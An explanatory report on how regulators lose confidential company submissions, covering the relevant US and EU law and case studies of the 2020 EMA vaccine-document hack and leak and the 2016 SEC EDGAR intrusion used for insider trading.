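# Breaches and leaks of confidential submissions held by regulators

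## What regulators hold in confidence and how they lose it

Regulators decide whether a drug may go on sale, whether a bank is sound and whether a chemical plant guards its stocks well enough. To make these decisions, they need confidential information from firms, which the law usually lets them demand. A submission is material that a firm gives a regulator because a law, a licence or an agreement requires it. Since 2016 intruders have broken into systems holding submissions from drug makers, listed companies, banks, insurers and chemical plants, and regulators have lost other material through their own staff and mistakes. Governments now also ask frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, for evidence of how dangerous those models are, which adds to the confidential material that governments hold.

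### Why regulators collect secrets

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will not approve a new medicine until the maker submits clinical trial data, the chemical formula, manufacturing details and information on how the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. United States* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. Reviewers need this information to judge whether the drug is safe and works, but a competitor could use much of it to copy the product.

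A listed company's earnings are sensitive until they are published. That often happens soon after they reach the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but anyone who reads them early can trade on them, as traders did after a 2016 intrusion into the SEC's EDGAR filing system. Bank supervisors produce confidential information as well as collecting it. Their examiners review loan files and risk controls and write down what they think is wrong with the bank. Publishing a harsh finding could start a run on deposits, and a bank that expected publication would have good reason to tell its examiners less. US plants with dangerous stocks of chemicals had to send the federal government their vulnerability assessments and site security plans until the legal authority for the chemical security programme lapsed in 2023.

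Confidential business information is material submitted by a firm that the regulator must protect because disclosure would harm the firm's competitive position. A drug formula is the standard example. Supervisory information is non-public material that a regulator produces or collects when it examines a firm, such as findings about a bank's weaknesses. Some submissions, such as a plant's security plan, fit neither category well, because they may be very useful to a saboteur even if they have no value to a competitor.

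### What security protects

Security specialists distinguish between a document's secrecy, its integrity (nobody has altered it) and its availability (the people who need it can get at it). An attack may damage only one of these. A thief who copies a file breaches its secrecy but leaves the original unchanged. Ransomware, which scrambles files until the owner pays, takes away availability.

The integrity of submissions gets less attention, though regulators depend on it heavily. If someone changed the trial results in a drug file, reviewers could approve the wrong product. Tampering can also happen after a theft. The people who took vaccine documents from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) in 2020 altered some of the correspondence before it appeared online, which left readers unsure what the agency's staff had written.

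Three more terms come up in nearly every account of a breach. Exfiltration means copying data out of a system without permission, not just gaining access to it. Investigators can often prove access but not copying, because the logs of outgoing traffic are incomplete or the intruder has wiped them. An agency that reports "no evidence of exfiltration" may therefore lack the records that would show it. Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and removal. A long dwell time lets the intruder learn where the valuable files are and, in an email system, read new messages as they arrive. A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers exploit before the maker has issued a fix.

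### Four ways of losing control

The most familiar way regulators lose confidential submissions is through an intrusion into their own systems. An outsider steals a password, tricks an employee or finds a weakness in a program the agency built for itself, and then reads whatever that account or server can access. How much the intruder gets depends largely on which files the regulator lets each user open and how long it keeps old files on the system.

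Regulators also use the same commercial products as thousands of other organisations, such as file-transfer tools and remote-access gateways. An attacker who finds a flaw in one of these products can attack many of the maker's customers at once, and may learn only afterwards that one of them is a regulator. This is still an intrusion, although the weakness is in the maker's code. If the flaw is a zero-day, even a careful agency has no fix to install, and its best protection is to have kept little data on the exposed machine. Once the maker issues a fix, customers who are slow to apply it remain at risk.

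Staff can leak a document without exploiting any technical flaw, so passwords and software patches don't prevent it. Someone with a legitimate reason to read the document passes it to a journalist, a trader or a future employer. The regulator can limit how many people see a file and record who opens it, but some staff have to read it for the regulator to do its work.

The fourth way is release by mistake, as happened at the FDA. Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals, a small New York company, had described in its application for the thyroid drug Unithroid the order in which it combined the ingredients and how it processed the active one. The FDA approved the drug on 21 August 2000 and, according to the company's complaint, posted those manufacturing secrets on its website the next day. The federal appeals court in Washington took that account as true for the purposes of its decision in *Jerome Stevens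 Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration* (D.C. Cir. 2005). The company discovered the posting itself in December and repeatedly asked the FDA to remove it. The last of the material came down on 23 January 2001, after five months in public view.

### Disclosure that the law allows

A regulator's deliberate, lawful release of a firm's material is not a breach, though the firm may be just as unhappy about it. Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone may ask a federal agency for its records. Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information, but since 2016 the agency must also reasonably foresee that disclosure would do harm, as Ropes & Gray's *Protecting Trade Secrets in FDA Submissions from FOIA Disclosure* (2025) explains. The protection may also lapse, because a firm's confidentiality labels on FDA records expire after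 ten years, and the law firm Finnegan (2022) cites at least one district court that took this to mean anyone could then obtain the information.

The EU has a similar right of access and exception for commercial interests. Bollen (2026), in *EU General Court*, describes a request for documents that BioNTech had given the EMA about its COVID-19 vaccine. The agency released them with some technical test results blacked out. The General Court, the EU's lower court, upheld the redactions because competitors could have used the figures to save time and money. It also rejected the idea that data enter the public domain just because a company submits them for a marketing authorisation. An appeal is pending.

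Companies sometimes dispute what a regulator may lawfully publish. When the FDA declines to approve an application, it sends the company a "complete response letter" listing the deficiencies. The agency used to publish these letters only after it had approved the drug. In September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, it released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish future ones promptly. An anonymous drug company petitioned the agency in April 2026, arguing that some of the letters disclosed confidential information and that the law did not authorise their release. The FDA has not acted on the petition, but it has asked Congress for explicit authority to disclose such deficiencies, which somewhat weakens any claim that its authority was already clear.

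### What the law promises

In the United States, the main general promise of confidentiality is a criminal statute, the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905). According to the text in the US Department of Commerce's *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, it covers federal officers and employees and a few closely related groups, including private-sector staff assigned to an agency. The Act forbids a broad range of conduct. An older version of the text, in NASA's *Disclosure of Confidential Information*, applies to anyone in those groups who "publishes, divulges, discloses, or makes known" protected information without legal authority. Offenders face a fine, up to a year in prison and the loss of their job.

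The statute leaves large gaps in protection for submitters. Prosecutors must prove that a federal officer or employee disclosed the information, according to the US Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived manual. The statute therefore does not cover employees of state regulators or foreign hackers, although other laws make the hacking itself a crime. It is also unclear whether an official who failed to install a patch has "disclosed" anything. Prosecutions seem to be rare. TRAC's *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, part of a research project that tracks federal enforcement, lists two for fiscal year 2026. The Supreme Court held in Chrysler Corp. v. Brown (1979) that a firm cannot sue under the Act. A firm can only ask a court to stop an agency from making an unlawful release, which helps if the agency gives warning but not after a theft.

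Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (European Union, 2016) forbids EU officials, even after they leave their posts, to disclose information covered by professional secrecy, "in particular information about undertakings, their business relations or their cost components". Article 78 of the EU AI Act adds a confidentiality duty for material that authorities obtain under that law.

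Unlike the American statute, Article 339 gives firms rights that they can enforce in court. The EU General Court's *DP and DQ v EIOPA* (2026), brought by two consultancies against the EU's insurance and pensions supervisor, restated this and the test for what the duty covers. The information must be known to only a limited number of people, its disclosure must be liable to cause serious harm, and the interests at stake must objectively deserve protection. The firms' accounts and client details easily met this test. But the court found that the supervisor did not have to ask for consent before sharing them with the assistants, the legal adviser and the outside investigator, because these people needed the files for their work. The firms appealed in June 2026 on a different point, the investigator's competence, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-603/26 P* (2026).

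### What a firm can recover

When a regulator loses control of a firm's secrets, the firm can sue whoever stole or misused them, if it can find that person. Suing the regulator is harder. No court in the United States or the EU appears to have awarded a firm compensation, in a reported judgment, because outsiders hacked its regulator. The closest decided cases concern material that officials published themselves.

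In the American case, Jerome Stevens sought more than $1.3 billion from the FDA for posting what the company said were its trade secrets. Sovereign immunity bars suits against the federal government without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act gives that consent for many wrongs by federal employees, but not for "discretionary functions", meaning choices that involve judgement and rest on public policy. A lower court dismissed the claims because it thought the company's real injury came from the FDA's policy choice to let rivals go on selling unapproved thyroid drugs. The D.C. Circuit reversed that ruling in April 2005. The company had claimed a separate injury from the disclosure, and both sides appeared to accept that federal law prohibits disclosing trade secrets, which leaves an official no discretion. The court decided only that the claims could go ahead, not whether the posting had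 cost the company anything. The FDA maintained that it had checked the competitors' applications and found that none had used the information.

A hacked regulator would have a better defence, because the firm would be complaining about weak security. Decisions about which systems to buy or which repairs to make first look much more like judgement and policy than posting a secret recipe does. The firm's best hope would be to show that the agency had broken a specific, binding security rule, since officials have no discretion to ignore one. In 2019 the same appeals court let federal employees sue the government's personnel office over the theft of their records, but they relied on the Privacy Act, which protects individuals, not companies.

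The other American route is the Constitution, which requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets count as property and that disclosing them can be a taking if the firm had good reason to expect secrecy when it submitted them. Vanda Pharmaceuticals used this argument against the FDA, alleging that reviewers had passed details of two of its drugs to makers of generic copies. It lost in January 2025, when the court found that the FDA had devised some of the specifications and that Vanda had already revealed the rest in a patent application. The Congressional Research Service reports that Vanda's appeal was still pending in late November 2026. Even a win would probably not help a firm whose data was stolen by hackers, because a taking has to come from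 an authorised act of government.

In the EU, the General Court ruled on a regulator's disclosure of confidential information in Idromacchine, a case named after an Italian maker of gas tanks. Mondaq's *European Commission ordered to pay compensation for publishing detrimental business information* says the company's tanks failed to meet certification standards and delayed a shipbuilding project that was receiving state aid. The European Commission named the company and described the failure in a published decision. In November 2011 the court ordered the Commission to pay €20,000 for the harm to the company's reputation. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Annual Report 2011* says the disclosure was enough by itself to count as a sufficiently serious breach, because the Commission could have made its point without naming the supplier and had no broad discretion to depart from confidentiality.

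That reasoning is hard to apply to a hack. A claimant must prove unlawful conduct, actual damage and a causal link between them. Where an institution has discretion, the court asks whether it manifestly and gravely disregarded the limits of that discretion. The EU General Court noted in the insurance supervisor's case that ordinary errors of assessment do not meet that standard. An agency with average defences that was breached by a skilled attacker could probably argue that it made, at worst, an ordinary error. The sums awarded are not large either. Latham & Watkins' *GCEU Awards €50,000 in Non‑Material Damages for Unlawful OLAF Data Disclosure* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the General Court awarded €50,000 to a scientist over personal information in a press release from the EU's anti-fraud office. An award of that size would barely cover the legal fees of a drug maker that had lost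 a manufacturing process.

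## The 2020 theft of vaccine documents from the European Medicines Agency

In late 2020 the EMA was reviewing two COVID-19 vaccines, one from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech and one from the American company Moderna. The companies had sent it confidential details of how they made and tested the vaccines, and its staff were discussing the weak points by email. Intruders copied some of the companies' files and some of the emails, and part of this material appeared on hacker forums within weeks. The agency then faced questions about the emails, which were largely genuine but which it did not feel free to discuss.

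### Disclosure in December 2020

The EMA first disclosed the attack on 9 December 2020 in *Cyberattack on the European Medicines Agency*, a notice of a few sentences that gave no details because the investigation was still running. BioNTech said the same day that intruders had accessed documents from its vaccine's regulatory submission, which were stored on an EMA server. *EMA Launches Investigation into Cyberattack* (BioPharm International, 2020) reports that BioNTech also said nobody had breached its own systems or Pfizer's, and that it knew of no trial participants whom the intruders could have identified. Moderna made a similar announcement on 14 December. *Documents leaked to the internet in wake of EMA cyberattack* (Oakes, 2021) reports that Moderna's documents came from discussions with the agency before a formal application.

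The agency's head, Emer Cooke, promised that the attack would not delay the vaccines. At the time, the EMA planned to decide on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine by 29 December and on Moderna's by 12 January, according to AFP's *Cyberattack 'won't affect vaccine delivery timeline'* (2020). It beat both dates, recommending the first vaccine on 21 December and the second on 6 January, according to Research Professional News' *European Medicines Agency insists regulatory process was not rushed*.

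Over the following weeks the agency described the loss in slightly more detail. It first referred to "a limited number of documents" belonging to third parties. On 22 December (Reuters, *European medicines regulator says cyberattack limited to one IT application*, 2020), it announced that the breach had affected only one application, which it did not name, and that the intruders had mainly wanted data on COVID-19 medicines and vaccines.

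Submitters could learn from the phrase "one application" how many systems the intruders reached, but not how much they could read there. The leaked material later turned out to include screenshots from several mailboxes. The security firm Cyble, quoted by Security Affairs, also found assessment reports, links to a login portal and images of internal pages.

### How the intruders got in

DutchNews.nl's *EMA hack was a targeted attack by foreign power, NOS source claims* (2020) reports that the intruders entered the agency's systems through an employee's account and were discovered because of logins at unusual times. The article adds that it was unclear how they had bypassed two-step verification, which requires a second proof of identity after the password.

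In March 2021, the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant cited sources who described two separate intrusions, one by Chinese spies and one by Russian spies. Reuters carried the report in *Russian, Chinese hackers targeted Europe drug regulator* (2021). According to a longer version of the story, published by The Health Master as *Russian, Chinese hackers targeted Europe drug regulator*, the Chinese spies got in through a German university and the Russian spies exploited flaws in the two-step login.

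A NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia cites the same newspaper for another step. According to CCDCOE's *Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine data modification and leak (2020)*, the attackers posed as colleagues in emails to selected employees, and malware in the emails let them intercept the agency's mail. The two accounts are compatible, since a deceptive email could yield a password and a flaw in the login could get the intruder past the second check. But the centre's entry is unfinished and makes at least one clear mistake in stating that the EMA informed Pfizer and BioNTech only after the altered documents leaked in January, since BioNTech had announced the breach on 9 December. The EMA has not published its own account of how the attackers got in.

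Estimates of how long the intruders had access also differ. De Volkskrant's sources said in 2021 that the Russians had access for more than a month, while a February 2025 headline on NL Times' *Russian spy* page gives four months. If the longer figure is right, the intruders got in around August 2020 and could have followed much of the vaccine review as it happened.

### The leak and what the hackers altered

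Stolen files were on hacking forums as early as 31 December 2020, according to NetSec.news' *Hackers Behind European Medicines Agency Cyberattack Publish Stolen COVID-19 Vaccine Data*. On 11 January the Italian security firm Yarix reported finding 50 of them on the dark web. The discovery led the Italian postal police to investigate, according to Berman-Gorvine's *Hacked Documents on COVID-19 Vaccines Were ‘Manipulated,’ EMA Says*. The EMA confirmed the leak on 12 January.

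Patnaik and Hordijk (2021), two reporters who worked on the files, found them on Raidforums, an English-language marketplace for stolen data, and on Rutor, a Russian one. Their account, *The European Medicines Agency's COVID-19 Vaccine Leaks*, dates the posts to 13 January, but the files first appeared earlier. The set ran to nearly 900 pages from the second half of November and included some 20 email exchanges between EMA officials, confidential staff reports, and presentations by Pfizer and BioNTech. Anonymous senders emailed copies to journalists and academics in several countries, and most attempts to get a reply from the senders failed.

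On 15 January the EMA announced that the perpetrators had "manipulated" some of the correspondence before publishing it, "in a way which could undermine trust in vaccines", but it gave no example. DW's *Hackers 'manipulated' stolen COVID vaccine papers* (2021) also quotes the agency as saying that some emails had appeared with "comments or additions by the perpetrators". Readers could reasonably have concluded that hackers had rewritten the emails.

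Ten days later the EMA clarified that "whilst individual emails are authentic, data from different users were selected and aggregated". The perpetrators had also taken screenshots from multiple folders and mailboxes and added their own titles. Patnaik and Hordijk quote two of the titles on the leaked files, "BIG DATA SCAM of Pfizer's vaccines" and "Astonishing fraud Evil Pfizer!!"

The alteration that the EMA described was mostly selective editing and presentation. Someone combined emails from different people's accounts and added a heading that steered how readers would interpret them. In its statements, the EMA did not identify any email in which the hackers had changed an official's words. But this kind of editing can mislead badly even if every sentence is real. An official's routine question about a batch looks like a cover-up under the word "fraud", and a reader can't tell which replies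 the editor left out.

### What the emails said about the vaccine

The most serious of the genuine material concerned manufacturing. The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine contains messenger RNA (mRNA), a fragile molecule that instructs cells to make a protein from the virus so that the immune system learns to recognise it. Cells need complete strands to do this properly. Manufacturers therefore measure "mRNA integrity", the percentage of the mRNA that is intact. (This has nothing to do with the integrity of a document.)

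*The EMA covid-19 data leak* (2021), a feature in the medical journal BMJ, examined the leaked files. In an email of 23 November, a high-ranking EMA official reported that RNA integrity had fallen from around 78% in the batches for clinical trials to 55% in the batches proposed for commercial sale. Nobody yet knew the cause. Patnaik and Hordijk, also drawing on the leak, gave figures of 69% to 81% for the trial batches and an average of 59% for the first commercial samples, with some as low as 51%. The agency raised with Pfizer two "major objections", its term for problems that a company must resolve before approval.

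The drop mattered because the evidence that the vaccine worked came from people who had received the trial batches. If the commercial product differed too much from those batches, the trial results might not apply to it. With less intact mRNA, cells might make less of the protein and the vaccine might protect people less well. Cells might also use the broken strands to make unintended proteins, which raised a safety question. EMA officials discussed whether laboratory data would be enough or whether Pfizer would have to supply more clinical data, which would presumably have taken longer.

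Two days later, an official wrote that the latest lots were "back at around 70-75%" and that this left the agency "cautiously optimistic".

Journalists who read the files disagreed about whether they showed that the agency had resolved the problem. Patnaik and Hordijk concluded that they did, because Pfizer had offered to adjust its manufacturing. The Dutch investigative platform Follow the Money found nothing in the documents to show whether the agency had its answers before it approved the vaccine, according to NL Times' *EMA pressured to approve first Covid vaccine quickly* (2021). Follow the Money's reading seems safer, because "cautiously optimistic" falls short of a conclusion and the evidence that Pfizer fixed the problem comes mostly from regulators' later statements.

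Health Canada, which was reviewing the same vaccine, gave the BMJ the fullest explanation. It said that Pfizer had investigated the cause and changed its process, which brought mRNA integrity back in line with the trial batches, and that Health Canada, the EMA and the FDA had then agreed that no concern remained. The EMA said that it was satisfied with the further information from Pfizer, and that the amounts of truncated mRNA, and of any protein made from it, were too small to be a safety risk. It did not say how truncated mRNA might affect the vaccine's efficacy.

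Steve Pascolo, an mRNA researcher in Zurich and a co-founder of the rival company CureVac, told Patnaik and Hordijk that early trials had produced immune responses with a single microgram of mRNA. The approved dose contains 30 micrograms, so even at 55% integrity it would have roughly 16 micrograms of intact mRNA, compared with about 23 at 78%. A vaccine with the lower amount is therefore unlikely to be useless, but an immune response to one microgram doesn't prove that it would have protected people equally well. If Health Canada's account is right, the batches people received did not have the lower integrity.

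Outsiders could not check this against a published standard. The BMJ asked regulators and manufacturers what percentage of intact mRNA they considered acceptable, and none would give a figure. The British regulator called the limit "commercially confidential", and the FDA referred the journal to Pfizer. Pfizer also declined to explain the cause, but pointed out that a German government laboratory tested each batch before release. A Pfizer spokesperson nonetheless said that the EMA's questions had been resolved transparently, according to MassDevice's *Early Pfizer COVID-19 vaccine doses may have had potency problems*.

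The emails also recorded political pressure. On 19 November the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, announced that the EMA could approve both vaccines before the end of the year. The next day an agency official remarked that there were "still issues with both". Noël Wathion, the EMA's deputy director, warned colleagues on 19 November of political fallout for the Commission if the EU approved the vaccine much later than Britain and the United States. A senior official described a call with the Commission that day as "rather tense" and at times "even a bit unpleasant".

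Both institutions denied any interference. The EMA approved the vaccine later than the British and American regulators, which counts against the idea that it simply gave way to pressure. The emails are good evidence that officials felt pressure, but much weaker evidence that it changed the decision.

### Why the agency could not easily rebut the leak

On 15 January the EMA told Patnaik and Hordijk's team that it "would not verify" the documents, because hackers had stolen them. Later that day it publicly acknowledged that the leak included its own internal emails. It also accepted, in answer to the reporters' questions about manufacturing, that the emails reflected actual discussions.

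The agency had reasonable grounds for initially refusing to list everything false or misleading in the 900 pages. Readers would have assumed that anything missing from the list was true, and the hackers would have had official confirmation of the most embarrassing emails. The hackers had also published only part of what they stole. If the agency had started commenting on individual documents, it would have had to do so for each new release, or people would have treated its silence as an admission.

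Publishing the originals would have let readers see the alterations, but many contained Pfizer's manufacturing data, which the agency had a duty to protect. The agency also repeatedly cited its obligations to the criminal investigation as a reason for saying little. Digital signatures or hashes, which can show that a file is unaltered, would have helped only partly, because much of the harm came from genuine emails presented under hostile headings.

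The agency was still able to direct people to its published assessment, which gave little detail on the disputed point. The assessment described the vaccine's quality as "sufficiently consistent and acceptable", but the BMJ found it unclear how the agency had satisfied itself about the batches.

Barbara Mintzes, a researcher on drug regulation at the University of Sydney, asked why the production problems had become public only through stolen documents. Brook Baker, a law professor at Northeastern University in Boston, argued for opening up companies' submissions and regulators' detailed assessments. If the exchanges had already been public, the hackers would have had less to reveal. Companies can legitimately object to publishing everything, as the General Court has since accepted for some of BioNTech's test results. But the EMA could probably have disclosed that it had raised two major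 objections and that Pfizer had changed its process, without publishing the percentages. It could then have pointed to a public record when the emails appeared.

### Whether "manipulated" was a deflection

Follow the Money accused the EMA's press office of answering questions about the manipulation reluctantly and inconsistently. It also reported that the agency had refused to provide proof, citing the police investigation. A Dutch government analyst summarised these complaints in an early 2021 note, the Dutch Ministry of Health's *Hack & Leak EMA ondermijnt vertrouwen Nederlanders in vaccins vooralsnog niet* ("EMA hack and leak not undermining Dutch trust in vaccines for now").

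The Commission's behaviour partly supports the criticism. On 15 January Patnaik and Hordijk's team asked it about political pressure on the agency. An hour after replying, the Commission hastily called a press briefing. Its spokesman, Stefan De Keersmaecker, told reporters that some documents seemed "to have been manipulated" and should be treated with "utmost care". Neither the Commission nor the EMA said which documents it meant. The warning therefore cast doubt on all the documents, including the emails about the Commission's own conduct. The EMA stated that individual emails were authentic only ten days later.

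The agency had a serious reason to issue a warning, however, because Europe had just begun its vaccination campaign and someone was circulating the agency's internal discussions under titles about fraud. *Cyberattack* (Mezher, 2021) quotes the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, who thought the manipulation pointed to someone who wanted to discourage vaccination by spreading disinformation about the review. The EMA also answered reporters' questions about mRNA integrity in some detail and published the fuller explanation itself, which suggests that it was not trying to change the subject.

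On balance, "manipulated" was a defensible word but a bad choice. Selecting, combining and retitling emails is a form of manipulation, but most people would understand "manipulated correspondence" to mean that someone had changed the text. Nothing public proves that the agency intended this misunderstanding, but it benefited from the misunderstanding for ten days. It could have prevented this by publishing its sentence of 25 January earlier, which revealed nothing about any particular email.

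### Who was behind it

Reports of a foreign state's involvement began within weeks of the attack. The German broadcasters WDR and BR suggested that a foreign power had targeted the agency, and a source told the Dutch broadcaster NOS much the same. In March 2021, De Volkskrant named a Russian intelligence agency and Chinese spies as the attackers. According to Engadget, the newspaper's sources placed the Chinese attack in the first half of 2020 and the Russian one later that year. The Russians reportedly wanted to know which countries were buying the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine and how much they had ordered.

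This attribution rests on anonymous sources close to the investigation who spoke to one newspaper. Reuters relayed the report but did not claim to have confirmed it. Russia has repeatedly denied Western accusations of hacking. No government or EU body appears to have formally blamed either country for the theft, and the technical evidence is not public. The earlier broadcasts also support the attribution, though they may rely on some of the same sources.

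Even if the attribution is correct, it doesn't show who published the files. The leaked emails date from November 2020, so Chinese intruders who got in during the first half of the year could have taken them only if they kept their access. The Russian intrusion fits the dates better. Jean-Michel Doan, an analyst at the French security company Sekoia, told Patnaik and Hordijk that Russian agents had used the same method of stealing and then leaking documents against the US Democratic Party and the World Anti-Doping Agency. The Dutch government analyst also thought that discrediting an authority in this way suited a state, but wrote that nobody could yet say with certainty who was responsible. The timing and method make it reasonable to infer that Russians were involved in the leak, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that they were inside the agency's systems.

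The Dutch police investigated the theft with the EMA, the EU institutions' computer emergency team and Europol, the EU's police agency. No authority appears to have announced an arrest, a charge or the closing of the case.

De Volkskrant returned to the case with a reconstruction in February 2025, and Barbara Kathmann, a Dutch member of parliament, questioned the government about it. Her questions, in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Kathmann (GroenLinks-PvdA) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken* (2025), cite the article for the claim that other EU countries had not acted on a 2021 warning from the Dutch police. They also suggest that it took weeks to establish where to send a request for an investigation. The minister missed the deadline for answering because several ministries had to agree on a reply. An internal memo by the Dutch intelligence service, AIVD's *Beslisnota bij beantwoording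 Kamervragen over bescherming tegen digitale aanvallen op internationale instellingen* (2025), notes the article's emphasis on Russian espionage but does not confirm that Russia was responsible.

Kathmann asked whether attacks on organisations such as the EMA, an EU body based in the Netherlands, could become more likely if the country does not, or may not, help to protect them. According to the memo, the national cyber security centre, and in some cases the intelligence service, can assist international organisations after an attack.

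### Costs and repairs

The leak seems to have done little immediate damage to public trust, at least in the Netherlands. The Dutch government analyst found that conspiracy-minded groups had eagerly shared news of the hack, mostly without the documents, and had soon moved on to other stories. Dutch willingness to be vaccinated was rising at the time. But the analyst was writing only weeks after the leak, and warned that the hackers might time further releases for the approval of AstraZeneca's vaccine.

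Pfizer and Moderna kept submitting material to the EMA after the theft. By November 2021 the agency was reviewing applications to extend both vaccines to younger children, according to its *2021 annual report*. The companies had little choice, since any company that wants to sell a vaccine throughout the EU must go through the EMA. Firms may keep submitting material to a regulator in this position even after their secrets are stolen from it, which weakens the commercial pressure on it to improve its security.

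The agency had held cybersecurity insurance since 2019 and recovered all its direct spending on the attack. It reported no payment to the companies whose documents were stolen.

During the investigation, the EMA hired a specialist outside company, which helped it add security measures. The agency later reported that it had strengthened its defences, was revising its security strategy and would follow this with a three-year improvement plan. It did not publish details of the measures. A regulator has good reason to keep such details from attackers, but a company deciding how much to put in its next submission could not tell from the report whether the agency had fixed the two-step login, reduced the number of files each account could open or started deleting old files sooner.

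## The 2016 intrusion into the SEC's EDGAR filing system

The hackers who broke into the SEC's EDGAR filing system in 2016 were after company earnings, which were valuable to them only until published. According to US prosecutors and the SEC, the hackers passed the figures to traders, who dealt in the companies' shares before the results came out. Investigators could therefore put a dollar figure on the theft, which is rare when a regulator loses submissions. The SEC later changed the deadline for investment funds to submit some of their most sensitive data.

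### Earnings in the test filings

EDGAR, short for Electronic Data Gathering, Analysis and Retrieval, is the system through which companies file reports with the SEC and the public reads them. Listed companies file annual and quarterly reports, and "current reports" on events such as new earnings or a change of chief executive. People view EDGAR documents more than 50 million times on a typical day, according to the *Testimony on "Oversight of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission"* (2017) by Jay Clayton, who had become the agency's chairman that May.

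Companies can also send EDGAR a test filing, hours or days before the real one, to check that the system will process it. Test filings do not have to contain real results, but some companies included them. Clayton (2018) gave Congress the example of a company checking the formatting of a draft earnings release. Sending the actual document is the surest way to find out whether it will load, and a finance team working to a deadline presumably did not want to prepare a second version with invented numbers.

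The SEC had no regulatory use for these early figures, because the test only had to show that the file worked and the real filing would contain the same results. Its servers still held them for a few minutes or days. Companies otherwise guarded this information closely, partly because an SEC rule, Regulation Fair Disclosure, forbids them to tell selected investors before everyone else.

### How the hackers reached them

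The SEC's civil complaint describes the break-in only in outline. The SEC (2019) alleges that Oleksandr Ieremenko, a Ukrainian hacker, bypassed EDGAR's authentication controls and then moved through the system to the test files. Clayton had told the Senate in 2017 that the intruders seemed to have exploited a defect in EDGAR's custom software. An agency that writes its own software has to find such defects itself, because there is no outside vendor to fix them and no other customer to report them.

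According to the criminal indictment in *United States of America v. Artem Radchenko and Oleksandr Ieremenko* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey), the hackers' methods included "directory traversal", a way of reaching a restricted area of a web server, and emails made to look as if they came from SEC employees. The emails infected several of the agency's computers with malware. The hackers allegedly used those computers to probe the network and gather information for further attempts on the test filings.

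The SEC had already sued Ieremenko in 2015 over the theft of unpublished press releases from newswire services, which companies use to announce their results. According to the indictment, the hackers entered EDGAR on 6 May 2016 from a Romanian internet address that he controlled and that investigators linked to the newswire thefts. Their browser also often sent the same uncommon line of identifying text. It is unclear when investigators made these links. If they already knew of the address in May 2016, the SEC's technical staff could have blocked it or set up an alert for it.

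On 10 May the group bought a server in Lithuania, using a Bitcoin address controlled by Artem Radchenko, the other man indicted. Between May and October they allegedly copied thousands of test filings to the server.

### Thirty minutes on 19 May 2016

The Justice Department's *Two Ukrainian Nationals Indicted in Computer Hacking and Securities Fraud Scheme* gives prosecutors' account of one trade. At 3:32 p.m., a company that they call Public Company 1 uploaded a test filing with its second-quarter results. The hackers copied it to the Lithuanian server six minutes later. Between 3:42 and 3:59, just before the stock market closed, a conspirator bought about $2.4 million of the company's shares. The company published its results at 4:02 and announced that it expected record earnings for the year. By the end of the next day, the conspirator had sold all of the roughly 121,000 shares for a profit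 of more than $270,000.

That is a return of about 11% in just over a day. The speed suggests that the group was watching for new uploads and had a trader ready with money. Sending the test filing only half an hour before publication did not protect the company. The indictment alleges that the hackers stole another of its test filings on 17 August, minutes after it arrived.

The SEC alleges that the traders dealt ahead of at least 157 earnings releases between May and October 2016 and made at least $4.1 million in total. That is about $26,000 per release, so the trade on 19 May earned roughly ten times the average. The hackers stole far more filings than the traders are known to have used. Many test filings probably contained nothing new, or results too close to expectations to move the share price.

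The companies lost little that they could have sued over, since they were about to publish the figures anyway. The most likely losers were investors who sold shares to the traders before good news or bought from them before bad news. Prosecutors still treated the companies as victims, arguing that the hackers had deprived them and the SEC of the right to decide when and how to disclose the information.

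### What became of the defendants

The SEC and federal prosecutors announced their cases on 15 January 2019. The SEC sued Ieremenko, two companies and six traders, two of them in Los Angeles, three in Ukraine and one in Russia. Some of the traders had also taken part in the newswire scheme. The SEC asked the court for penalties and the return of the profits. It also pursued four other parties who had profited when the traders used their accounts.

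The indictment charged Ieremenko and Radchenko, both from Kyiv, with 16 counts of fraud, computer fraud and conspiracy. The wire fraud charges carry up to 20 years in prison and the others up to five. Radchenko's alleged job was to recruit traders. He kept notes explaining that every American company must report its results to the SEC.

Neither man appears to have stood trial, which would leave the criminal allegations untested by a jury. In July 2020 the US State Department offered up to $1 million for information leading to the arrest or conviction of each man. At least some of the traders seem to have settled with the SEC.

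### A year to recognise the damage

The SEC's technology staff discovered the intrusion in 2016, repaired the defect and reported the incident to US-CERT, the federal government's computer emergency team. Clayton later testified that his staff believed the repair had worked. The dates are consistent with this, since the thefts in the indictment stop in October 2016. However, prosecutors say the conspiracy continued until March 2017, and the hackers may have kept trying to get back in.

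But the agency did not work out what the intruders had taken or why they wanted it. Clayton learned of the intrusion only in August 2017, through an investigation by the SEC's Enforcement Division, whose analysts had looked for a common element behind the traders' success. The analysts worked for the same agency as the people who had repaired the software, but the agency still took about a year to connect the trading to the intrusion.

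Michael Piwowar was an SEC commissioner throughout 2016. In *Statement on Cybersecurity*, a short note written after the disclosure, he said he had only recently heard about the intrusion "for the first time". Meanwhile, he and his fellow commissioners, who vote on the SEC's rules, had been deciding what further information companies and funds should send to EDGAR.

The SEC disclosed the intrusion on 20 September 2017, after working hours and in the middle of a long statement about its cybersecurity programmes, as Law360's *Making Sense of the SEC Data Breach* points out. The agency said that it had fixed the flaw promptly after discovering it and did not believe that the intruders had seen personal data. It soon learned that this belief was wrong, because one of the test filings contained the names, dates of birth and social security numbers of two people.

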